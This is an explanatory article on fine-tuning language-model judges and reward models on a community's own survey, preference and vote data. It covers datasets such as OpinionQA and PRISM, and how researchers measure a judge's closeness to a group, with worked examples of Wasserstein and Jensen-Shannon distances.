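# Fine-tuning language-model judges on a target community's own opinion and preference data

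## What does it mean to train a judge on a community's own data?

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, ranks or labels text in place of a human rater. Developers use judges to grade other models, for example by having one pick the better of two chatbot answers. They also use them to train other models, by rewarding a chatbot for the answers that a judge scores highly. A reward model is a judge that gives each answer a single number. It usually learns from preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which of them a person preferred. Under the standard training rule, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

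P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two items have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. If one leads by 2 points, its probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the labels.

The labels come from people who disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply expresses hope that the user's faith will bring strength, and another reminds the user that healing takes time. One set of users prefers the spiritual reply, and another prefers the secular one. A reward model trained on their pooled labels learns a single ranking. If 60% of the labels favour the secular reply, the model scores it about 0.4 points higher, even when the person asking is devout.

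Real people disagree much as they do in this invented example. Zhang and colleagues had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose between replies written to express different values. In every country, the choices ranged widely from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. Almost all the English replies that 21 language models gave to the same prompts expressed secular and self-expressive values, a combination that covered only 41% of the human preference scores.

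Developers train a judge on a community's own data to try to get rankings that fit that community, such as a party's voters, a country's residents or a forum's members. A prompted judge gets an instruction naming the group, but its weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets) remain unchanged. To make a tuned judge, developers change the weights, or train an attached module, using data that the group produced.

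### Four kinds of community data

Survey answers are the most orderly kind of community data. Each record holds a question, a fixed list of options, the option a respondent chose, and usually details about the respondent such as age, party and religion. A typical item asks whether men make better business executives than women, with options from "agree strongly" to "disagree". Researchers usually combine a group's answers into a response distribution, the share choosing each option, and rarely train on single respondents. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) treats each option as a possible reply to the question and the group's share as that reply's score, so the scores for one question sum to one.

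Preference labels are closer to what a judge does. The simplest record is a preference pair. Some datasets keep more detail. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, a record contains a person's message, a model's reply, and a score from 1 to 100. Scores can be converted to pairs (a reply scored 80 beats one scored 55), but the pairs don't record how strong the preference was, so the scores can't be recovered from them.

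Each record in vote data is a post or comment and its vote tally from forum members. Two comments under the same post form a preference pair when one has more upvotes than the other, so the pairs can be collected without paying raters. The drawbacks are that voters are anonymous and that a tally also depends on how many people saw the comment.

The last kind of data is the community's own text, such as news articles, sermons, and threads of posts. This text has no labels. A model further trained on it learns which words tend to come next in the community's text, and researchers have to infer a judgment from the model's predictions, for instance by checking to which of two statements the model assigns a higher probability.

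Survey answers can also be turned into preference pairs. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from an international values survey and used language models to write a realistic dilemma for each respondent, with one reply that fits the respondent's answers and one that doesn't. This produced roughly 500,000 synthetic preference pairs for 20 countries. The labels therefore reflect respondents' views only indirectly, through a language model. The pairs still keep most, but not all, of the national signal in the survey. In a check on five countries, a simple classifier identified a respondent's country 89.4% of the time from the original answers and 78.0% of the time from the synthetic pairs, compared with 20% for guessing.

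A judge can output a choice, a score or a distribution, and a single choice or score can hide disagreement within a group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a crude Reddit comment about men who legislate on women's bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was on a five-point scale. The men all chose the second or third point. Two of the women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the midpoint and one chose "very offensive". Both groups have the same average, so a judge that outputs one score can't distinguish them, and a judge that outputs one choice leaves out the raters who chose something else. To get a distribution, researchers label the options A to E, ask the model for a letter, and use the probability it assigns to each letter as its estimate of the share of the group that would choose that option.

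Most deployed models have had further training to follow instructions and please users, which tends to concentrate the probability on one option. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that OpenAI's now-retired text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% on a single answer. Newer models show the same tendency. On a scale from 0 (all the probability on one option) to 1 (an even spread), the instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested averaged 0.27, while the base models, which have had only the initial training on raw text, averaged 0.92.

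### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new and much smaller set of examples. For each example, the training program computes how much probability the model gave to the desired output, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Over thousands of examples, these adjustments change the model's answers even when the prompt no longer mentions the group.

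The desired output depends on the data. For survey answers, Zhao and colleagues describe one method that draws example answers in proportion to the group's shares. If 60% of a group chose "agree", about 60% of the training examples for that question have "agree" as the answer, and the model that best fits them gives "agree" a probability of about 0.6. Training only on the most common answer would push that probability towards 1 and leave out the minority's answers. For a reward model, developers add a small final layer that outputs a number, and train the model either on preference pairs or directly on the group's shares.

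Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation, and a developer serving fifty communities this way would need fifty full copies. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the model's large grids of weights fixed. It adds to each one the product of two thin grids, and training changes only the thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million numbers, while thin grids of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The developer can keep one shared model and store a small file of additions for each community.

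### Three shared datasets

OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues built, covers the United States. It takes 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns and privacy to whether respondents trust their spouse with money. Some polls had about 2,500 respondents, and the largest had more than 10,000. Their answers give response distributions for 60 demographic groups, each defined by a single trait, such as region, age, religion, income or party. Many later experiments use a smaller version with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions.

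GlobalOpinionQA does something similar for countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It contains 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's surveys abroad and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international project that tracks people's beliefs. It treats each country as a single group. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that a national average hides much variation within the country, and a judge trained on these averages will have the same limit.

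Unlike participants in the other datasets, those in PRISM rated chatbot replies instead of answering a pollster. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through an online work platform at the end of 2023. All of them filled in a survey about themselves, and 1,396 then talked with models. They wrote their own opening messages, some on anything they liked, some on their values, and some on a subject that divides people where they live. Up to four models replied, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset holds 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 scored replies.

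PRISM is the most relevant of the three for training a community judge, but its coverage is the thinnest. Agarwal and colleagues point out that all its participants speak English, more than 65% are white, and over 40% come from the United States or Britain. Its 1,500 participants are spread over 75 countries, so most countries have only a few. A reward model also can't learn that a congregation prefers spiritual answers if its members were never shown any. Zhang and colleagues tried four standard methods of steering a chatbot on PRISM and found that they struggled to move it towards traditional or security-minded values, because the replies participants chose from differed too little in the values they expressed. In a separate test on everyday prompts, a set of four replies sampled in the usual way included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Asking one model to write four replies that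 "represent diverse values" raised that to 60%.

### Why a prompt is often not enough

Collecting data and tuning a judge is worth the effort only if naming the community in the prompt doesn't work well enough. Early evidence suggested that prompting helps, but not enough. Santurkar and colleagues told nine models to answer as members of a given US group. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but the models still matched some groups much better than others.

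Durmus and colleagues showed that a prompt can overshoot, replacing a model's Western default with a caricature of the target population. They asked an Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, while about 31% of Russians had chosen that answer. When told to answer as someone from Russia, it raised that probability to 73.9% and gave "morally acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen the latter.

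These models date from 2022 and 2023, so newer ones might not have the same problem. In September 2026, Occhipinti and colleagues ran a much broader test, this time on judges. They had 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters (11 base and 12 instruction-tuned) rate how intimate tweets are, how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite workplace emails are. For comparison, they used 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were known. Each model rated each text once with no profile and once for every matching profile, such as "Black" or "Black woman". The researchers then scored both predictions from 0 to 1 for how closely they matched that group's ratings, so the difference between the two scores isolates the effect of the profile.

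Without a profile, the judges matched white and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as judges, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged.

That near-zero average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. In the instruction-tuned judges, a profile helped on average when it named white people, men, or people with a high-school or college education, and did harm when it named women, Asian people, Black people, or people with graduate degrees. The largest loss for a single trait was 0.033, for Black raters, which is equivalent to moving about 13% of the judge's probability one step further away on the five-point scale. On offensiveness alone the loss was 0.074, and for Black women it was 0.087. So adding "you are Black" to the prompt to represent Black raters makes the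 judge represent them slightly worse, on average, than giving it no instruction.

The reason seems to be the same caricature that Durmus and colleagues saw. The shift in the judges' ratings depends on what the model associates with the group label, and only loosely on how the group itself rates. On a 0-to-1 scale of offensiveness, Black raters averaged 0.052 above the overall mean, and the profile raised instruction-tuned judges' ratings by 0.080. Women rated almost at the mean, but the profile still raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. On politeness, Asian raters rated below the mean, but the profile raised the judges' ratings.

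The effects are small on average, all three tasks are in English, and each text had only about six ratings, so many of the group distributions rest on one or two people. The researchers found that having so few ratings inflates the default gaps between groups, but every instruction-tuned model still matched white raters better than Black raters after they corrected for this. The harm from profiles also appeared under a differently worded prompt. Bigger models matched people better overall but responded no better to profiles. The study didn't test any of the leading commercial models, so the result may not apply to them.

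A demographic label describes a person only crudely, so a judge might do better if the prompt spelled out what the person values. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EVALUESTEER* with 288 simulated user profiles, which combined 18 sets of real answers to the World Values Survey with 16 combinations of style preferences, such as concise or wordy and warm or cold. For 24 prompts taken from PRISM, GPT-4o wrote replies that lean towards opposite values, then rewrote each in different styles. Crossing profiles with replies gave 165,888 comparisons in which the right choice follows from the profile. They tested six judges on these comparisons, including two trained reward models and four prompted language models, among them GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

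With no information about the user, the judge that went on to do best picked the right reply 42% of the time. With the full profile, about 200 statements of value and four of style, it reached about 75%. When the prompt contained only the statement relevant to the question, accuracy rose above 99%. That last figure is partly a result of the test's design, since Ghate and colleagues had kept only the replies that a stronger model, GPT-4.1, sorted perfectly under those conditions. Still, the 25-point gap suggests that the judges could apply a stated value but had trouble finding the relevant one among 200. By default, all six judges favoured secular replies. When one reply matched the user's values and the other the user's preferred style, and the prompt didn't say which should take priority, the judges favoured style by an average of 33 percentage points.

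All six judges are well behind the models of late 2026, so 75% is a result for that generation rather than an upper limit. The more lasting difficulty is that a real community seldom has a tidy list of its values, so someone has to write one before it can go in a prompt.

None of this proves that tuning works better than prompting. The most direct evidence from real people is about chatbots. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. They preferred both versions fine-tuned on PRISM ratings to one with a description of the participant in its prompt. But the version tuned to each individual did only slightly better than the one tuned on everyone's ratings, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from personalization. Researchers have also compared prompted and tuned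 judges on Reddit communities.

### Predicting a group is not endorsing it

When a judge gives a spiritual reply a higher score than another answer, the score can be a claim that most members of a group would prefer that reply, which a survey can show to be wrong, or a verdict that the reply is better. Which of these it means depends on the data behind the judge and on what the developer does with the score.

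The data can record raters' own preferences or their view of what their community values. The PRISM participants scored replies according to their own preferences. Agarwal and colleagues asked raters in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. They chose this wording because a small pool of online raters doesn't represent a nation, but a secular Brazilian can still say what most Brazilians believe. Such answers are evidence about how well a model predicts a country's common values, but they don't show that the raters want a chatbot to express those values.

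Opinion surveys leave the same gap. Before their conversations began, PRISM participants rated the importance of a language model reflecting their own values or culture at 54 out of 100 on average, with answers spread across the whole scale. They rated the importance of factual responses at 89 on average. Many people seem to hold firm views without especially wanting a model to reflect them. A judge trained on a survey showing that a group is religious would therefore have no firm basis for predicting that the group wants religious replies.

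It also matters whose judgments the prediction covers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes a hypothetical country made of two equal groups. In one, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% for the country as a whole. A developer who checks only the national figure would approve this model as a judge even though it is wrong about both groups.

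When a judge's scores are used to train a chatbot, the chatbot is rewarded for saying whatever the judge predicts the group would like. If the group holds racist views, an accurate judge will reward racist answers. Santurkar and colleagues raise this case and warn against treating a close match with a group's opinions as a benchmark to optimise. They offer their measure as a way to find out whose views a model reflects, and leave its developers to decide whose views it should reflect.

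## How do researchers measure how close a judge is to a community?

Suppose a group answers a question with four ordered options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and its answers split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Before training, a judge gives each option a probability of 25%. After training on the group's answers to other questions, it gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The judge is now closer to the group, but how much closer depends on the measure.

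### Comparing two distributions

Top-choice accuracy is the crudest measure:

top-choice accuracy = questions where the judge's most probable option is the group's most popular one / all questions

It suits tests on individuals, since each person picks only one option, and Zhao and colleagues use it for that. For a group, it ignores everything about the split except which option is most common. The trained judge gets this question right, but so would a judge that gave "strongly agree" 97% and the other options 1% each. A judge that predicted 35/40/20/5 would get it wrong, even though that is close to the real split.

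Most survey studies use the Wasserstein distance instead, which counts how much probability has to move, and how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other. For ordered options numbered 1 to N, the calculation compares running totals:

W(P, Q) = |F_P(1) − F_Q(1)| + |F_P(2) − F_Q(2)| + … + |F_P(N−1) − F_Q(N−1)|

Here F_P(i) is the share of the group that chose option i or an earlier one, and F_Q(i) is the probability the judge gives to the same options. The group's running totals are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. The untrained judge's are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so the gaps are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to a distance of 0.75. The trained judge's totals are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, for a distance of 0.25. The 97/1/1/1 judge has a distance of 0.69, only slightly closer to the group than the untrained judge, and the 35/40/20/5 judge has a distance of 0.20, closer than the trained one.

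The largest possible distance is N − 1, so in a plain average a question with seven options can count for much more than one with three. Santurkar and colleagues therefore divide each distance by N − 1 and subtract the result from 1, which gives an alignment score between 0 and 1. The worked example scores 0.75 before training and 0.92 after. Papers such as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) still use this formula. Others, such as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), also divide by N − 1 but don't subtract the result from 1, so a lower score is better.

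Numbering the options treats every step as the same size, but the step from "agree" to "disagree" may matter more than the one from "strongly agree" to "agree". The distance can also be short when the model misses a minority's answer entirely. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a group splits 70/20/10 and a model predicts 70/30/0. The model misplaces only 10 points of probability, but it gives no probability to an answer that one person in ten chose.

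Some questions have no order at all, such as which country is the greatest threat. The numbering is then arbitrary, and so is the Wasserstein distance. A common alternative is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

KL(P‖M) = sum over the options of P × log₂(P/M)

JS divergence = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

JS distance = √(JS divergence)

Researchers use the average because KL(P‖Q), which compares the two distributions directly, becomes infinite if the judge gives zero probability to an option that somebody chose. With base-2 logarithms, both the divergence and the distance run from 0 to 1. In the worked example, the divergence falls 86%, from 0.094 to 0.013, and the distance, which is its square root, falls 63%, from 0.306 to 0.113. The size of the reported improvement therefore depends on which measure the researcher uses.

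Neither version accounts for the order of the answer options. If a group splits 70/10/10/10, a judge that wrongly moves 20 points from the first option to the second gets the same Jensen-Shannon distance as one that moves them to the fourth. The Wasserstein distance does account for order, and is 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, also ignores order. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) uses total variation as its main measure, while *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses it only for questions with unordered options and uses a rescaled Wasserstein distance for the rest.

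A good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) asked 17 models to predict how a Reddit community's approval would divide among several comments, usually about four. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.113, but picked the most popular comment only 9.6% of the time, well below what guessing would achieve. Grok-4 had almost the same divergence, 0.114, but picked it correctly 34.5% of the time. This may happen because, when the real shares are close together, a nearly even prediction gets a low divergence however it ranks the comments.

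### Comparing choices and rankings

Reward models give scores rather than distributions, so researchers usually test them on preference pairs that they kept out of training:

pair accuracy = pairs where r(preferred reply) > r(other reply) / all pairs

Guessing which of two replies a member prefers gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are, so a reward model that scores the preferred reply slightly higher gets the same credit as one that scores it much higher. The highest possible accuracy also depends on how much the group's members disagree. If 60% of members prefer one reply and 40% the other, even the best judge agrees with a randomly chosen member only 60% of the time. An accuracy of 62% could therefore be poor for one group and close to the best possible for another.

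The choice of test pairs matters just as much. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained reward models on PRISM ratings from seven countries and tested them on people whose ratings they had held back. For each country, one test set had all the pairs from those people, and the other had only the pairs where the country's label contradicted a general-purpose reward model. The general model scores zero on the second set by construction, so a judge that reversed all its verdicts would score 100% there without having learned anything about the country. On the full set, that judge would score about 41%, since the general model averaged 59%. Oh and colleagues therefore warn that a high score on the contradicting pairs may indicate a skewed model.

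For votes, the usual question is whether a community would approve of a comment, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Pick one approved comment and one unapproved comment at random:

AUROC = P(the approved comment gets the higher score) + ½ P(the scores are tied)

Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The score needs no cut-off between "approved" and "not approved", so *The Language of Approval* (2025) prefers it to accuracy for finding promising posts. But a judge can rank comments fairly well and still reject nearly all of them when it has to approve or reject each one.

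AUROC also depends on which comments the researchers count as approved. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) took 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. They labelled a comment "high" if its score was in its community's top 5% and "low" if it was below the 70th percentile, sampled the two classes equally, and left out everything in between. This makes the labels cleaner, but a judge that can separate the two classes may still poorly rank the comments in between, which a forum also has to rank.

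A judge that answers only yes or no is at a further disadvantage. For example, a judge that scores two approved comments 0.9 and 0.4, and two unapproved comments 0.5 and 0.1, ranks three of the four approved-unapproved pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. If it instead answers yes to comments scoring above 0.45 and no to the rest, it accepts one comment of each kind, and its AUROC drops to 0.5. In VASTU, the language models returned labels while the smaller text classifiers produced graded scores, so the gap between their AUROCs may exaggerate the real difference.

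### A uniform guess and the sampling floor

A distance of 0.25 is hard to interpret without a reference point. The obvious upper one is the distance between a uniform guess and the group, which is 0.75 in the worked example. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) calls this distance an "upper bound" and reports an average of 0.178 for 22 US groups in OpinionQA. A judge that is confident and wrong does worse than a uniform guess, as several of the paper's prompted models did, so this isn't a true bound. It also varies with the question, because a uniform guess is very close to a group that is evenly split, even if the judge has learned nothing about that group.

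The lower reference point is above zero because the survey's own figures contain chance error. A different random sample of the same group would have given slightly different shares. Suh and colleagues estimate the size of this error by resampling. From a group's n respondents, they draw n at random, putting each one back after the draw, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the new sample's answer shares, using the survey's weights, and measure the Wasserstein distance to the original shares, averaged over all questions. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the mean. Drawing whole respondents rather than single answers keeps each person's answers together.

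The result is the sampling floor, which averages 0.031 on OpinionQA. A judge that somehow knew the true opinions of the entire group would still be about this far from the survey. If a judge gets below the floor, it has probably picked up the accidents of one sample, which is no use for predicting the group. (Two separate surveys of the same size would differ by about 1.4 times as much, because both would contain error.)

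Small groups have higher floors because chance error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents. If half of a group agrees with a statement, the typical error in that share is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 respondents and 5 points with 100. Suh and colleagues' floors follow this pattern, at 0.012 for white Americans, 0.079 for Hindus and 0.089 for Muslims. In one of the polls behind these figures, 66.1% of respondents were white and 0.7% were Muslim, a ratio of about 94 to 1. The square-root rule would make the floor for Muslims a little under 10 times as high as the floor for white Americans, and the reported floor is about 7 times as high.

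With the floor in hand, researchers can calculate the share of the gap closed, which Suh and colleagues call "relative improvement":

share of the gap closed = (distance before − distance after) / (distance before − sampling floor)

If the floor in the worked example is 0.05, training closes (0.75 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 71% of the gap, compared with a 67% fall in the distance itself. Subtracting the floor makes little difference here, but it matters for small groups. For Muslim respondents, one of Suh and colleagues' models reduced the distance by 21%, which closed 38% of the gap.

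For a single question, dividing by N − 1 doesn't change the share, because the division cancels out. The share depends heavily on the starting point. If the untrained judge had started at 0.45 instead of 0.75, the same trained judge would have closed only 50% of the gap. A researcher can therefore get an impressive percentage by starting from a badly prompted model, so readers also need the final distance.

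### Naming the wrong group

A judge could close 71% of the gap without learning anything specific to the group. Training on surveys might teach it that people rarely split evenly across four options, or that extreme answers are unpopular, and this would bring its predictions closer to almost any group's answers.

The group-swap test separates what a judge has learned about a specific group from its general improvement. Researchers name group A in the prompt and measure the distance from the judge's prediction to A's real answers. Then they name group B, keep everything else the same, and measure the distance to A's answers again. Suppose the trained judge predicts 40/30/20/10 when the prompt names A and 25/30/25/20 when it names B. The distances to A are 0.25 and 0.65, so naming the right group helps. If the judge predicts 40/30/20/10 for both, the difference is zero and all of its improvement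 is general. Researchers should also run the test with B's answers as the target, because the name "B" might just make the judge's predictions erratic.

Suh and colleagues also require the penalty for naming the wrong group to grow with the real disagreement between the groups. Confusing postgraduates with college graduates should carry a smaller penalty than confusing them with people who never finished high school. Their tuned model showed this pattern, unlike the untrained one. By the same logic, the penalty should be almost zero on questions where the groups agree. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including such questions, since a model that predicts differences there is amplifying stereotypes.

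A judge that exaggerates the differences between communities can still pass the swap test. If it predicts 80/15/5/0 for A and 5/10/25/60 for B, those predictions are 0.50 and 1.65 away from A's real answers. The gap between the two distances is much larger than before, but the judge's prediction for A is now twice as far from A's answers. Researchers therefore have to read the swap test together with the plain distance, and it helps to check whether the predicted groups differ from each other by as much as the real ones do.

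Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured this directly for countries, using four language models, three prompting methods and two survey domains. In all eight combinations of model and domain, the method that the usual distance measures favoured most often also reduced the differences between countries the most. They tested prompts rather than tuned judges, but choosing a tuned judge by its average distance carries the same risk.

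### Which published figures can be compared?

The number 0.25 appears twice in the worked example. It is the trained judge's Wasserstein distance, and it is also the untrained judge's distance after division by N − 1. A reader who overlooks the division would think that the two judges were equally good. Published work uses at least six different scales:

| Source | Figure reported | Wasserstein distance rescaled to 0–1? | Better |
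|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | 1 − Wasserstein distance | Yes | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues, OpinionQA | 1 − Wasserstein distance | Yes | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues, GlobalOpinionQA | 1 − JS distance | Not used | Higher |
| Suh and colleagues | Wasserstein distance | Probably | Lower |
| *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* | Wasserstein distance | Yes | Lower |
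| *Beyond Marginal Distributions* | Wasserstein distance or total variation, by question type | Yes | Lower |
| Oh and colleagues, GlobalOpinionQA | 1 − JS distance | Not used | Higher |
| Lin and Wei | JS divergence | Not used | Lower |
| Meister and colleagues | Total variation | Not used | Lower |

The entry for Suh and colleagues is an inference. Their printed formula omits the division, but they probably did divide, because 0.178 would be a remarkably small undivided distance for a uniform guess on contentious questions.

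An alignment score of 0.90 and a rescaled Wasserstein distance of 0.10 are the same result, but Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon figures can't be converted into each other. Zhao and colleagues use one for US groups and the other for countries, so a higher score on one dataset isn't evidence that its groups are easier to predict. An average of Wasserstein distances that were not rescaled for each question's number of options can't be converted afterwards either, unless every question has the same number of options. Whether higher or lower is better can also vary within a paper. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a Wasserstein-based score where higher is better and two measures where lower is better.

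Two figures on the same scale may still come from different tests. Oh and colleagues report GlobalOpinionQA results for only four countries, which they selected partly because their method had done best there on PRISM, so these results aren't comparable with Zhao and colleagues' average over 14 countries. Researchers can also obtain the judge's distribution in different ways. They can read the probabilities of the answer letters, sample many answers and count them, or ask the model to state percentages. Wu and Bodhwani caution against treating these three methods as interchangeable.

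## How well can a model learn to judge from survey answers?

The sampling floor and the share of the gap closed both come from an experiment in which Suh and colleagues trained four language models to predict how groups of Americans answer polls. They built a dataset, SubPOP, from 53 Pew polls on subjects such as online dating, coronavirus vaccines and racial attitudes. It pairs 3,229 training questions with the response distributions of 22 groups, for about 70,000 records. They tested the models on OpinionQA's 500 contentious questions, which come from other Pew polls, and on 133 questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, a survey run by a different organisation, NORC at the University of Chicago.

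Each training record contains a question, a description of a group, and the group's response distribution. One question is about how likely a woman is to miss out on a job or promotion while an equally or less qualified man gets it. The options run from A, "very likely", to D, "very unlikely", with E for people who refused to answer. The group description is itself a survey question with an answer, such as "Which part of the United States do you currently live in?" followed by "South". The model assigns each letter a probability based on the question and group description, and training moves those probabilities towards the shares of Southerners who chose each option.

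Many poll questions make no sense outside their questionnaire, so Suh and colleagues gave GPT-4o examples and had it reword the questions with as few changes as possible. In one example, a general question about objects that people keep for spiritual purposes and the item "A cross" become "Do you have a cross for spiritual purposes?" Suh and colleagues also gave every group the same number of records, so Muslims count as much in training as white Americans, although Pew interviewed far fewer Muslims.

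### Why train on the whole distribution?

How training adjusts the model depends on the loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits the record. Suh and colleagues used the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

loss = sum over the options of P × ln(P/Q)

Here P is the group's share for an option and Q is the model's probability. The loss is zero when the two distributions match, and it becomes very large when many people chose an option to which the model gives almost no probability. The group in the earlier example splits 50/30/15/5. A judge that gives every option 25% has a loss of 0.24, and one that predicts 40/30/20/10 has a loss of 0.03. The overconfident judge that predicts 97/1/1/1 has a loss of 1.18, although its Wasserstein distance was slightly better than the uniform judge's.

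Each training step raises or lowers the model's raw score for an option in proportion to P − Q, the group's share for that option minus the model's probability. For the uniform judge, which gives all four options the same probability, these differences are +0.25, +0.05, −0.10 and −0.20. The changes shrink to zero as the model's probabilities approach the group's shares.

A developer can use the same data in two simpler ways. One is to train only on each group's most popular answer, as *CultureLLM* (2024), an early method for adapting models to national cultures, did. The other is to copy each answer in proportion to its share, as Zhao and colleagues describe. Suh and colleagues compared both with training on the full distribution, using Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Before training, the distance between the model's answers and those of the groups in OpinionQA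 was 0.173. Training on the top answer reduced it only to 0.163, which closes 7% of the gap. Training on 50 copies per question reduced it to 0.110, 100 copies to 0.107, and the full distribution to 0.106. Copying works almost as well as the full distribution because it preserves the shares, apart from rounding, but it needs 50 or 100 times as many records.

Rewarding a model for popular answers can make its answers less varied. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a reward for each. The reward was the share of people in the respondent's country who had given that answer, so a model earns the most by always giving the most common one. If a country splits 50/30/15/5, doing so earns 0.5 on average, while answering in those proportions earns 0.365. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen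 3.5 9B on individual respondents from 38% to 48%, but the spread of its answers fell from 73% to 21% of the spread of people's real answers. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes a reward that balances individual accuracy against the fit to each group's distribution, which might avoid this loss of variety.

### How close do the trained models get?

Each of the four models moved much closer to the polls. The distances below are averages over all questions and the 22 groups, so lower is better:

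| Model | OpinionQA before | OpinionQA after | Gap closed | General Social Survey before | General Social Survey after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 47% | 0.206 | 0.121 | 49% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 49% | 0.196 | 0.113 | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 47% | 0.187 | 0.115 | 47% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 41% | 0.160 | 0.096 | 50% |
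| Uniform guess | 0.178 | – | – | 0.208 | – | – |
| Sampling floor | 0.031 | – | – | 0.033 | – | – |

Before training, Llama-2-7B barely beat a uniform guess even though its prompt named the group. Afterwards it was closer to the polls than an untrained model ten times its size. Size made little difference once the models had trained, since the 70B model finished only 0.012 ahead of the 7B one on OpinionQA. But even the best result is still three times the sampling floor, so training removed roughly half of the error that a perfect predictor would avoid. (The abstract gives a reduction of "up to 46%", but the largest fall in distance in the table is 42%.)

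The scores before fine-tuning depend on the prompt. Llama-3-70B scored 0.138 when the prompt described the group in a question and answer, the format used in training. It scored 0.209, worse than a uniform guess, when prompted to answer as a member of the group. Adding the group's real answers to five similar questions didn't help on OpinionQA either, although Suh and colleagues suspect that the output format they required was partly to blame.

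The gains were fairly even across groups. For Llama-2-7B, the share of the gap closed ranged from 38% for Muslims to 54% for liberals. After training, the model's answers were still much further from those of Hindus (0.160) than from those of white Americans (0.097). But the floor is also much higher for Hindus, and the model was about equally far above it for both groups (0.081 for Hindus and 0.085 for white Americans). Most of the apparent disadvantage for Hindus could therefore be chance error in a small sample. Suh and colleagues think the gains were even because every group had the same number of records.

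These were base models, but most people use instruction-tuned models as judges. When Suh and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B, its distance on OpinionQA fell from 0.308 to 0.109, close to the base version's. On the General Social Survey it fell from 0.383 to 0.148, still well above the base version's 0.121. Training seems to have removed most of the chat model's overconfidence, but the improvement carried over less well to another pollster's questions.

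All these models are now obsolete, and newer ones may need less tuning. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how US adults, and six groups of them, would split on 59 economic questions. The questions come from one of the polls in OpinionQA, and all have four options. Without tuning, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.267, against 0.582 for a uniform guess. These distances must not have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because a rescaled distance can't exceed the total variation distance, which was only 0.271 for the uniform guess. Rescaling Claude's distance, by dividing it by three, gives 0.089. On the same poll, tuning reduced Llama-2-7B's distance from 0.158 to 0.087. The comparison is rough because the groups and the choice of questions differ, but a strong 2026 model without tuning seems to do about as well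 as a small 2023 model with it. Neither study tuned a model as strong as Claude, so how much tuning would improve one is unknown.

### New topics, new pollsters and new groups

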